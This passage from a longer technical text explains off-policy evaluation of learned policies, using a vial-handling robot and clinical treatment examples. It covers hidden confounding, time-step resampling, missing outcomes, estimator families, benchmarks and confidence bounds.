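Of the 500 patients who receive the drug, 170 (34%) die. Of the 500 who don't, 130 (26%) die. The drug appears to increase deaths, although giving it to everyone rather than to no one would cut the death rate from 35% to 25%. Importance weights cannot correct this bias. Based on the records, every patient had a 50% chance of treatment, so an analyst evaluating a policy that always gives the drug would weight all 500 treated patients equally and estimate a death rate of 34%. The effective sample size would be 500, which would make the estimate look reliable.

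The vial robots are less exposed to this problem. If the old policy is software and the logs contain everything it received as input, nothing else can have influenced its choices. The problem can still arise if technicians sometimes took over, or kept cracked vials away from the robot, for reasons the logs don't record.

No test on the records alone can rule out hidden confounding, but sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. One tool limits how far an unrecorded cause can shift the odds of treatment. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit $\Gamma$ of this form:

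$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\text{true odds of treatment}}{\text{odds estimated from the records}}\ \le\ \Gamma .$$

They then look for the lowest and highest policy values consistent with both the data and the limit. With $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma=1.5$, a recorded probability of 50% could be anything from 40% to 60%. In the example, the death rate would then be between 28.3% and 42.5% if everyone received the drug, and between 21.7% and 32.5% if nobody did. These ranges overlap, so the data no longer support the conclusion that the drug is harmful. The overlap starts at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.31, a small shift in the doctor's behaviour. The actual $\Gamma$ in the example is 4, since the recorded odds are 1 to 1 and the true odds are 4 to 1 or 1 to 4.

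*Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) instead limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two patients with the same record. By that measure, the confounding in the example is 16. The paper shows that even a little confounding at every decision can badly bias an evaluation. A factor of 1.3 at each of ten steps could make a trajectory's weight wrong by a factor of nearly 14. The paper's method gives useful bounds when the hidden cause directly affects only one decision, such as the choice of initial treatment.

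A simpler tool is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} .$$

The E-value, $E$, is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole observed association. If the observed risk ratio, $RR$, is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating $E$. In the example, $RR$ is 34/26, or 1.31, and $E$ is 1.94. Looking gravely ill is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and multiplies the risk of death by at least 2.5. Both ratios are well above 1.94, so it is strong enough to explain away the association.

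The E-value is convenient for a single choice between two treatments, but it doesn't account for confounding that builds up over many decisions. Neither tool measures how strong the hidden causes are, so someone who knows the ward has to judge that. Leaving a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, out of the analysis and seeing how much the estimated odds shift gives a rough guide. If they shift by a factor of 2, a conclusion that fails at 1.31 is not very credible.

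### Time steps that change the story

Hospital staff record measurements and treatments at irregular times. Most researchers group these records into equal time steps before any analysis, which can introduce errors that the checks above won't find. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of learned treatment policies and found that 43 had grouped their data this way.

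Suppose an analyst divides the data into steps from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, and a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:10 and raises the insulin rate at 9:20. As a precaution, analysts commonly pair each action with measurements from the previous step, so that the policy never learns from measurements taken after the action. The higher insulin rate then appears to be a response to blood sugar before 8:00, and the high reading that caused it appears to be its result. In real intensive-care data, Frost and colleagues found that this reversed the apparent order of over 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that fell in the same step.

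They then measured the consequences with 30 virtual diabetes patients. They trained policies on the same simulated records, either unprocessed or grouped into time steps, and ran them in a simulator with irregular decision times. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the data. For policies trained on grouped data, fitted Q-evaluation on that same data estimated returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved in the simulator. Estimates from unprocessed data were reasonably accurate.

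The simulator was simpler than a real patient, and the gaps between its decisions were random, whereas a nurse checks a deteriorating patient sooner. The exact size of the effect may therefore not carry over to hospitals. Still, the experiment shows that holding out test data is not enough, because if the team prepares the training and test data in the same faulty way, the test will appear to confirm a wrong result.

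Shorter steps reduce these distortions but make trajectories longer. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. On validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps, because shorter steps give the new policy more chances to differ from the clinicians. Yet under one of the two training methods, policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most consistently overall. Choosing a step length just to raise the effective sample size would therefore be a mistake.

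Grouping can also erase information that more data grouped the same way will not restore. One patient's blood sugar might be 60 and then 180 within a step, while another's stays at 120. Both averages are 120. A policy that stops insulin after any reading below 70 would treat these patients differently, but the grouped data cannot distinguish them. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for a single decision, the policy's value remains recoverable exactly when, for each action, all the histories merged into one record have the same importance weight.

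They also examined HeartSteps, a study that used phones to encourage people to walk. Suppose a policy depends on whether someone took fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. When the researchers grouped the step counts into five-minute intervals, they could not tell whether this was true at 6% to 7% of the decision times. With 30-minute intervals, they could not tell at 33% to 51%, depending on where the intervals began. Adding the 40-minute total back to the data resolved every case. The laboratory should keep the raw timestamps and, if it has to summarise, keep the exact quantities that the new policy will use.

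### Outcomes missing for a reason

Some trajectories end before the outcome is known. Standard estimates can still be valid if the recorded data fully account for which outcomes are missing, but they can be biased if an outcome's chance of being missing depends on the outcome itself. Suppose a vial-handling robot's log ends whenever a technician presses the emergency stop, and technicians mostly press it when they hear glass crack. The complete trajectories will then make the robot look safer than it is.

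Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, simulated patients who were more likely to drop out when they were doing well. They ran each experiment 250 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the policy's true value. When they ignored the missing data, the interval contained the true value in 90% of runs with 500 trajectories and 82% with 1,000. More data made the problem worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts raised the figure to between 93% and 98%.

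The researchers also took 4,490 complete sepsis trajectories and removed later data using a rule that made patients with better consciousness scores more likely to drop out. The estimated value of the clinicians' policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction raised it to 0.99. On the original sepsis records, where about 72% of patients had incomplete trajectories, the correction changed the estimates only slightly. This may mean the bias there is small, but nobody knows why each outcome is missing.

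The correction depends on a "shadow variable", which must be related to the outcome but have no further influence on whether the outcome goes missing. Wang and colleagues used the patient's previous consciousness score. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) shows how to use the patient's next recorded condition instead, which avoids the need for an extra variable. This works for a patient who skips a quality-of-life questionnaire but still has blood tests afterwards. It doesn't help when the records stop completely, as they do after the robot's emergency stop. Either choice of variable has to be justified by medical or engineering knowledge, because the observed data alone cannot show why the rest are missing.

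### When the audit fails

If the audit fails, the laboratory can narrow the claim. In the two-action example, 100,000 ten-step trajectories gave an effective sample size of only about 98. If the new policy makes just the first two decisions and the old policy makes the other eight, the effective sample size is 25,000. The laboratory could also limit the new policy to vial types for which the old policy varied its grip, provided the robot can recognise other vials and use the old policy for them.

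Keeping the target policy closer to past practice also helps. If the target policy in the example picked A with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, the 100,000 trajectories would count as about 54,500. Pei and colleagues did this at a second hospital by mixing each new policy with the estimated clinician policy. They required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients in a validation group and capped each patient's share of the weight in that group at 10%. The estimated advantage of their policy fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This hospital also had different patients and fewer treatment options, so the mixing doesn't explain the whole change. But a policy that stays close to current practice usually has less room to improve on it, and passing the audit gives no information about the original, unmixed policy.

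Neither approach removes hidden confounding or restores lost timestamps. Fixing those problems requires new data that records exact times, outcomes for interrupted attempts, and the doctor's reasons for each dose. New data can also improve coverage if some choices are random. In the two-action example, 100,000 new trajectories with an even chance of A or B at each step would be worth about 67,600 trajectories, nearly 700 times as much as the old logs. Randomising treatment also breaks the link between the doctor's unrecorded impressions and the choice of drug, but it is acceptable only where doctors consider both options reasonable for the patient.

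## Estimating how the new policy would perform from logged data

If the logs pass the audit, the laboratory can use them to estimate the new policy's value. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the estimators into four families. Importance sampling reweights the recorded returns. Model-based methods learn a simulator from the logs and run the new policy in it. Value-function methods, such as fitted Q-evaluation, learn the expected return directly. Doubly robust methods combine a learned prediction with importance weights.

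They can be compared on the two-action example, where the true answer can be calculated. Suppose a trajectory always succeeds if both actions are B and succeeds 75% of the time otherwise. The target policy produces two Bs 36% of the time, so its true value is $0.64\times0.75+0.36\times1=0.84$. The old policy's value is 0.76.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's return $R_i$ by its importance weight $w_i$ and takes the average:

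$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i .$$

Suppose 48 of the 64 AA trajectories in the log succeed, along with 24 of the 32 mixed ones and all 4 BB ones. The estimate is $(0.25\times48+1.5\times24+9\times4)/100$, or 0.84, which is the new policy's true success rate. Recording one BB success as a failure would lower the estimate to 0.75.

Another log from the same old policy might contain 66 AA trajectories with 50 successes, 32 mixed ones with 24 successes, and only 2 BB ones, both successful. The estimate from this log is 0.665. Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs is the true value, but with 100 trajectories its error is typically about 0.18. About one log in ten contains seven or more BB trajectories, and the estimate from such a log is usually above 1, which is impossible for a success rate.

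The estimate of 0.665 is low because the log has too few BB trajectories, which carry by far the largest weights. The weights add up to 82.5 instead of 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the actual total:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{66.5}{82.5}=0.81 .$$

The weighted estimate has a typical error of only about 0.05 in this example, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals that trajectory's return, whatever the target policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows and is about half a percentage point here with 100 trajectories. The estimate also never falls outside the range of the recorded returns, so it can look reasonable even when one trajectory has nearly all the weight.

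Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}\,r_t^{(i)},\qquad \rho_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)} .$$

Per-decision importance sampling leaves out the ratios for actions taken after a reward, because those actions cannot affect the reward and their ratios only add noise. This helps with anaesthesia, where every minute has its own reward, but makes no difference for the vial robot, whose only reward comes at the end. If the two policies in the example ran for ten steps, the weight on the first reward would have a variance of 1,023 under ordinary importance sampling and 1 under the per-decision version. Both methods would weight the last reward by the product of all ten ratios.

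Dividing by the average weight at each step combines both improvements. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this version as the most practical of the family. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that it tended to be the most accurate of the four they tested. It suits cases where trajectories are short, the new policy is similar to the one that produced the logs, and the logged policy's action probabilities are known. Unlike most methods in the other families, importance sampling assumes nothing about how one situation leads to the next.

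### Learning a model or a value function

A model-based estimate uses the logs to fit a model of what tends to happen after each action, then runs the target policy in that model. For the log with only two BB trajectories, the simplest model is three success rates: 50/66 for AA, 24/32 for mixed and 2/2 for BB. The target policy produces these sequences 16%, 48% and 36% of the time, so the estimate is $0.16\times0.758+0.48\times0.75+0.36\times1$, or 0.84. The shortage of BB trajectories does little harm because the frequency of each sequence comes from the target policy, not the log.

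A model learned from the log works well when there are few possible situations and the log contains many examples of each. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so its model has to generalise, and the model's errors build up over a trajectory. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 63% of its 100-step trajectories will go wrong at least once. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is hard to measure from the data. In the complex tasks that Voloshin and colleagues tested, learned models did much worse than the best value-function methods.

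Fitted Q-evaluation avoids having to predict the next image. It learns only $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the target policy. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a function $Q_0$, usually zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, from situation $s$ and action $a$ to reward $r$ and next situation $s'$, compute a label: the reward plus the value that the current function predicts for $s'$ under the target policy.
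3. Fit a new function to these labels by least squares.
4. Repeat until the function has taken the whole trajectory into account or has stopped changing. Then average its predictions over the starting situations and the target policy's first actions.

Each round solves

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{Q\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the function class, the set of functions that the regression can choose from.

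In the log with two BB trajectories, suppose AB and BA each occurred 16 times, with 12 successes each. The first round estimates the success rate after each pair of actions. The second round averages these rates over the second action. After a first action of A, the expected success rate is $0.4\times0.758+0.6\times0.75$, or 0.753, and after B it is $0.4\times0.75+0.6\times1$, or 0.9. Averaging over the first action gives an estimate of $0.4\times0.753+0.6\times0.9$, which is again 0.84.

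Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need the behaviour probabilities, which makes it useful when doctors made the recorded decisions. Voloshin and colleagues found it the best of the direct methods (those that learn a model or a value function) when data were limited. They also thought it was perhaps the only direct method that could reasonably be adapted to continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements.

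### How fitted Q-evaluation fails

The method can fail when its description of the situation omits relevant information. Suppose the regression uses only the latest action in the two-action example. After a B, it averages the AB trajectories, which succeed 75% of the time, with the rarer BB trajectories, which always succeed, and predicts 80%. The final estimate approaches $0.4\times0.75+0.6\times0.8$, or 0.78, however large the log becomes. Importance sampling would still approach 0.84.

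Missing data can be worse. If the log contained no BB trajectories, the regression would have to extrapolate their success rate from the others. A simple function would probably predict 75%, making the estimate 0.75. If two Bs in a row actually broke every vial, the true value would be 0.48, but the log and the estimate would be unchanged.

A third failure happens even with unlimited data and a function class that contains the correct answer. Suppose situation 1 always leads to situation 2, which then repeats forever. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The log contains the two situations equally often, and the discount factor is 0.95. The function class requires the prediction for situation 2 to be twice the prediction for situation 1, which the correct values satisfy because twice zero is zero.

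If the loop starts with predictions of 1 and 2, the next labels are $0.95\times2 = 1.9$ for both situations. No function in the class can predict 1.9 for both, and the closest fit is 1.14 and 2.28. Every further round multiplies the predictions by 1.14, so after 50 rounds they are about 700 and 1,400. Jiang and Xie describe this kind of divergence as a known result from 1996 and say researchers commonly see similar instability with neural networks.

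The missing condition is called Bellman completeness. It requires that, for every function in the class, the class can also represent the average of the labels computed from that function. Adding functions to the class does not reliably fix the problem, because the class must then also represent the average of the labels computed from each new function. A larger class can therefore violate the condition even when a smaller one satisfies it.

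### What recent theory says about when it can work

If Bellman completeness holds, fitted Q-evaluation needs much weaker coverage than importance sampling. Let $C_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often the target policy reaches a situation and action and how often the log contains them. Jiang and Xie prove a bound of this form for a closely related method, ignoring constant factors:

$$|\hat V-V(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

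Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class and $n$ is the number of recorded steps. Their analysis of fitted Q-evaluation is similar, but it requires the log to cover each time step separately. If the two-action example runs for ten steps and the situation never changes, $C_\pi$ is 3, whereas the largest importance weight is $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

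*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) says that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. It suggests fitting value functions and testing whether the mismatch between predictions and labels on held-out data grows with trajectory length. If the mismatch grows, the function class is unsuitable. A good result is weaker evidence that the class is suitable, because a wrong function can also have a small mismatch.

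*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) studies what can replace completeness. If the function class is only known to contain the target policy's true values, the data needed can grow exponentially with trajectory length, even when coverage is good. If the class contains the true values of every policy, the data needed can still grow with the number of possible situations, which is enormous for a robot with a camera.

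Tkachuk and colleagues prove that accurate evaluation is possible if the data are complete trajectories, the behaviour probabilities are known, the log covers everything that any policy could reach, and every policy's value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their method is not ordinary fitted Q-evaluation. For trajectories of $H$ steps, a coverage ratio of at most $C_0$ and an error of at most $\epsilon$, the number of trajectories that suffices grows as

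$$\frac{C_0^5\,H^7\,d^3}{\epsilon^2} .$$

Doubling the trajectory length multiplies this by 128. With ten steps, ten features, a coverage ratio of 2 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 32 trillion before constants and logarithms. The result matters in principle because the growth is no longer exponential, but a laboratory could not use it to plan data collection.

Zhao and colleagues address the more practical case of a few long trajectories, such as months of insulin pump data from a handful of patients. They prove that their estimate becomes accurate if either the number of trajectories or the number of steps is large enough. They assume that the current record contains everything relevant from the past and that $Q$ is a sum of smooth functions of one variable each, only a few of which matter. The second assumption would fail for a drug that is dangerous only when a patient has both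 low blood pressure and poor kidney function.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, with $\rho$ as the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the learned prediction and $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. Jiang and Li extended this to trajectories by working backwards from the last step:

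$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)}=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate after the last step is zero, and the estimate of the policy's value is the average of $\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(1)}$ over the log.

Even a crude prediction helps. Suppose the laboratory predicts a 75% success rate whatever the robot does. The formula then simplifies to 0.75 plus the average of $w_i(R_i-0.75)$. For the log with two BB trajectories, this is $0.75+(66.5-0.75\times82.5)/100$, or 0.80. Ordinary importance sampling is the same estimator with a prediction of zero, and it gave 0.665. Here are the methods' estimates from that log, along with their typical errors over many logs of the same size:

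| Estimator | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.665 | 0.18 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, constant prediction of 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, with both actions recorded | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the weights or the prediction is right. If the weights are right, the weighted correction cancels the prediction's error on average. If the prediction is right, the differences between outcomes and predictions average zero after every action, so the correction also averages zero, even with the wrong weights.

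Suppose the laboratory doesn't know the behaviour probabilities and wrongly estimates that the old policy chose B 25% of the time instead of 20%. With unlimited data, the estimates would approach these values:

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Doubly robust, constant prediction of 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Doubly robust, correct predictions | 0.84 | 0.84 |

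When both parts are wrong, the answer is wrong too, though its error here (0.03) is smaller than that of the prediction (0.09) or the weights (0.17). The error is not guaranteed to be this small. With long trajectories, a modest error in the behaviour probabilities can make the weights so inaccurate that the correction makes the estimate worse. Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods could do worse than the prediction alone when they had to estimate the behaviour policy from limited data.

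Some noise remains even when the predictions are good. Jiang and Li prove that the method reduces only the noise from the old policy's random choice of actions. If the same grip breaks a vial only some of the time, the estimator still multiplies that randomness by the weights. Jiang and Li also show that, in certain settings, no unbiased estimator could have a lower variance.

To keep the estimate unbiased, the laboratory has to fit the prediction $\hat Q$ on different data from the data it applies the formula to. It can fit $\hat Q$ on the data reserved for choosing a candidate, then apply the formula to the safety data. In Jiang and Li's experiments on improving policies, the safety check accepted more good policies with this estimator than with importance sampling, and gave the same protection against bad ones.

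Later variants are designed to limit the effect of extreme weights. Weighted doubly robust estimation divides by the total weight, as weighted importance sampling does. MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill introduced in 2016, uses the weighted correction for the early part of a trajectory and the prediction alone for the rest. It chooses the best mixture of estimates made with different switching points.

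### Weighting by how often each policy visits a situation

Multiplying ratios over time is unnecessary if the laboratory can estimate how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the target policy would spend taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of the log that consists of such steps. Then

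$$(1-\gamma)\,V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{D}\!\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\;r\right],$$

where the average is over the steps in the log. There is one ratio per step and no product.

The difference is large when the situation never changes. In the ten-step version of the two-action example, the ratio is always 0.5 or 3. A log of 100,000 trajectories contains a million steps, which are worth about 500,000 equally weighted steps. Weighting whole trajectories instead gives an effective sample size of about 98 trajectories. But if the description of the situation has to include the whole history, the ratios become the same products as before and the advantage disappears.

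Nobody has run the target policy, so $d^\pi$ is unknown. Methods of this kind therefore look for weights under which the discounted number of visits to each situation equals the number of trajectories that start there plus the number that arrive from elsewhere. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this leaves the learner with no observed labels and no standard held-out score for choosing its settings. The estimates can also be unstable when the log contains few of the situations that matter.

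The remedy adjusts the size of the estimated weights but keeps their order. After the adjustment, visits and arrivals balance on average among steps with the same weight. This helps if the original weights rank the steps correctly, but it doesn't help with situations missing from the log.

The laboratory can reuse these weights for several harm measures, such as broken glass and excessive force, whereas fitted Q-evaluation needs a new function for each. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) proposed replacing the products in a doubly robust estimate with the weights. The resulting estimate is accurate if either the weights or the value function is accurate.

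### What the benchmarks found

Voloshin and colleagues ran the first large comparison, with 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and counted how often each estimator's error came within 10% of the lowest:

| Estimator | Share of conditions near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 23.7% |
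| Weighting by visits | 19.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

No estimator was near the best even a third of the time. A test of the common belief that long trajectories are the main problem started from short trajectories and similar policies. Lengthening the trajectories made errors about ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times larger. In Enduro, a racing game with 1,000-step trajectories, no direct method convincingly beat using the average recorded return as the estimate, which assumes that the new policy is exactly as good as the old one.

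These results are old and covered only problems with a limited set of actions, whereas a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. In 2021, Fu and colleagues released a larger benchmark called DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation). According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE scores estimators in three ways: the error of the estimate, how well the estimates rank a set of policies, and regret, which is the value lost by choosing the policy that looks best. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that DOPE took its policies from different stages of a single training method. The 2023 paper built a more varied set of policies, using two training methods and several levels of random variation in the actions, and also measured the risk of selecting a bad policy.

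A safety decision needs accurate estimates of how well each policy performs, not just a good ranking. Suppose three policies have true success rates of 80%, 84% and 88%, and an estimator gives 90%, 94% and 98%. The ranking is perfect and the regret is zero, but all three policies would appear to meet a requirement of 90%, although none does. Ranking also becomes less reliable as policies move away from the logged behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for methods that keep policies close to the logged behaviour, but the correlations were quite low for a less restricted method on difficult walking tasks.

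Newer work still uses the older estimators as baselines. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates artificial trajectories for the target policy and compares this method with fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation, visit weighting and two model-based methods, using ten target policies of varying ability per task. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) compares its learned model with five estimators from DOPE. Both papers score estimators on error, ranking and regret, so the same caution about safety decisions applies to their results.

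*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) finds that a least-squares fit can estimate the mean return poorly when some rewards are extreme. Its method learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. In 400 repetitions of a test where rewards had occasional values so extreme that their variance was infinite, all of the method's estimates of the mean fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the least-squares estimates fell outside that range and were wrong. This advantage matters when returns can include rare, enormous losses, but not for a vial robot whose return is always 0 or 1.

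### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

A benchmark can run every target policy to find its true value. The laboratory cannot do this before release, so it has to choose from what it knows about the problem. The guidance from Voloshin and colleagues suggests these starting points:

- Weighted per-decision importance sampling for short trajectories and similar policies.
- Fitted Q-evaluation when the policies differ greatly or the same action can have different results, especially with little data.
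- Visit weighting for long trajectories and similar policies, if the situations are simple enough to compare reliably.
- MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation when the function class is clearly inadequate, for example because the records omit part of the situation that affects the outcome.

They also recommend the simplest method when several would work. This guidance is sensible but rough, because a team often cannot tell how inadequate its function class is.

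Choosing the value function that best matches its labels on held-out data can favor a wrong one because, unlike in ordinary regression, the labels depend on the function being tested. Suppose that after the robot grips a cap, its fingers slip half the time, and the attempt fails if they slip and succeeds if they don't. The correct predictions are 0.5 before the grip, then 0 if the fingers slip or 1 if they don't. The first prediction is always 0.5 away from its label, so the total squared mismatch is 0.25. A wrong function that predicts 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, has a mismatch of $0.25^2$ at each of the two steps, for a total of 0.125, half that of the correct function.

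Jiang and Xie explain that most standard methods cannot choose between two value functions even when one is exactly right, and they describe an algorithm, BVFT, that can. It groups situation-action pairs so that each function gives a single value to all the pairs in a group. This grouping defines a simple function class that avoids the divergence problem, and BVFT then checks which function is consistent within that class. The algorithm still needs the data to have good coverage, and the exact condition is complicated to state and hard to check.

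A more direct way to test an estimator is to apply it to a policy whose performance the laboratory already knows. If the laboratory has used two earlier versions of its robot policy, it can estimate the newer version's success rate from the older version's logs and compare the estimate with the observed rate. An estimator that fails this test is a poor choice, but passing shows only that it worked for a change of that size. The new policy may differ much more from the one that produced the logs.

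The laboratory should make its choice before looking at the safety data, because reporting the highest of five estimates would mean selecting for luck.

### Why agreement between estimators can mislead

Estimators that give similar answers do not necessarily provide independent confirmation, because they may all rely on the same assumption. In the earlier two-action example, the description of the situation leaves out the first action. The true value is 0.84, but four estimators give 0.78 even with unlimited data: fitted Q-evaluation, a learned model that uses the same description, visit weighting, and a doubly robust combination of visit weighting and fitted Q-evaluation.

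Ordinary importance sampling would approach 0.84 because it doesn't use that description to predict outcomes. But with 100 trajectories its typical error is 0.18, so the laboratory could reasonably dismiss a different answer as noise. It would need about 10,000 trajectories, which reduce the typical error to 0.018, to see the gap of 0.06 clearly. A disagreement that large would be worth investigating, but the laboratory could learn nothing about the missing action from agreement among the other four.

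All the estimators in this section share some assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists two that must hold before an estimate can be read as the effect of using the new policy. One is that there is no hidden confounding. In the earlier example of the gravely ill patients, importance sampling, regression and doubly robust estimation would all give the same wrong death rate.

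The recorded outcome must also be the result of the recorded action. Suppose a worn gripper applied only half the force that the old policy commanded, but the log recorded only the commands. Every estimator would then use the results of a gentle grip as if they came from a firm one. If the laboratory repaired the gripper before installing the new policy, the robot could break vials more often than any of the estimates predicted.

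## Turning the estimate into a lower confidence bound

Ordinary importance sampling gave the laboratory an estimate of 0.84 from one log of 100 trajectories and 0.665 from another, although the same old policy produced both logs. The safety test needs a number that exceeds the new policy's true value in at most 5% of logs. The usual way to get one is to subtract a margin from the estimate. If the margin is too small, the test can approve a bad policy because a log happened to give a high estimate. If it is too large, the test may reject even good policies.

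### Why weighted returns are hard to bound

A weighted return is a trajectory's return multiplied by its importance weight. In the two-action example, it is 0 for a failure and 0.25, 1.5 or 9 for a success. Only 4% of trajectories have a weighted return of 9, but they contribute 0.36 to the mean of 0.84.

Longer trajectories make this imbalance much worse. Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps on a simplified version of Mountain Car, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. If a weighted return of a billion occurred once in ten billion trajectories, it would add 0.1 to the true mean, yet a log of ordinary size would almost certainly not contain one. The log therefore provides little evidence of how often the largest values occur, and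 a bound that must allow for all of them needs an enormous margin.

### Three standard bounds

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent weighted returns between 0 and $b$, with average $\bar X$ and sample variance $S^2$. Each weighted return has expected value $V(\pi)$, the policy value. Each of the following bounds holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

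The margin depends only on the number of trajectories and the largest possible value $b$, so it has to be wide enough for the most variable data possible in that range, even if the actual data vary very little.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance in the log:

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this bound can be much tighter for a reliable policy, whose results vary little. The last term accounts for the fact that a small log can miss rare large values and so underestimate the variance.

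Anderson's bound uses every value in the log. With the weighted returns sorted as $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$ and $z_0=0$, it is

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac in+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right\}.$$

This amounts to replacing the largest values in the log with zeros and taking the average again. The square root in the formula is the share of values to replace. Anderson's bound depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible one, but it requires all the weighted returns to come from the same distribution, so a laboratory that had changed its old policy halfway through the log could not use it.

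In the two-action example, $b$ is 9. With 100 trajectories and $\delta$ at 5%, Hoeffding's margin is 1.10, so the lower bound is −0.26. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.48 for the variance plus 0.78 for the range, so the bound is −0.42. Both bounds are useless because a success rate cannot be negative. Anderson's bound replaces the top 13.6% of values in the log, including all four BB trajectories, with zero and gives 0.34.

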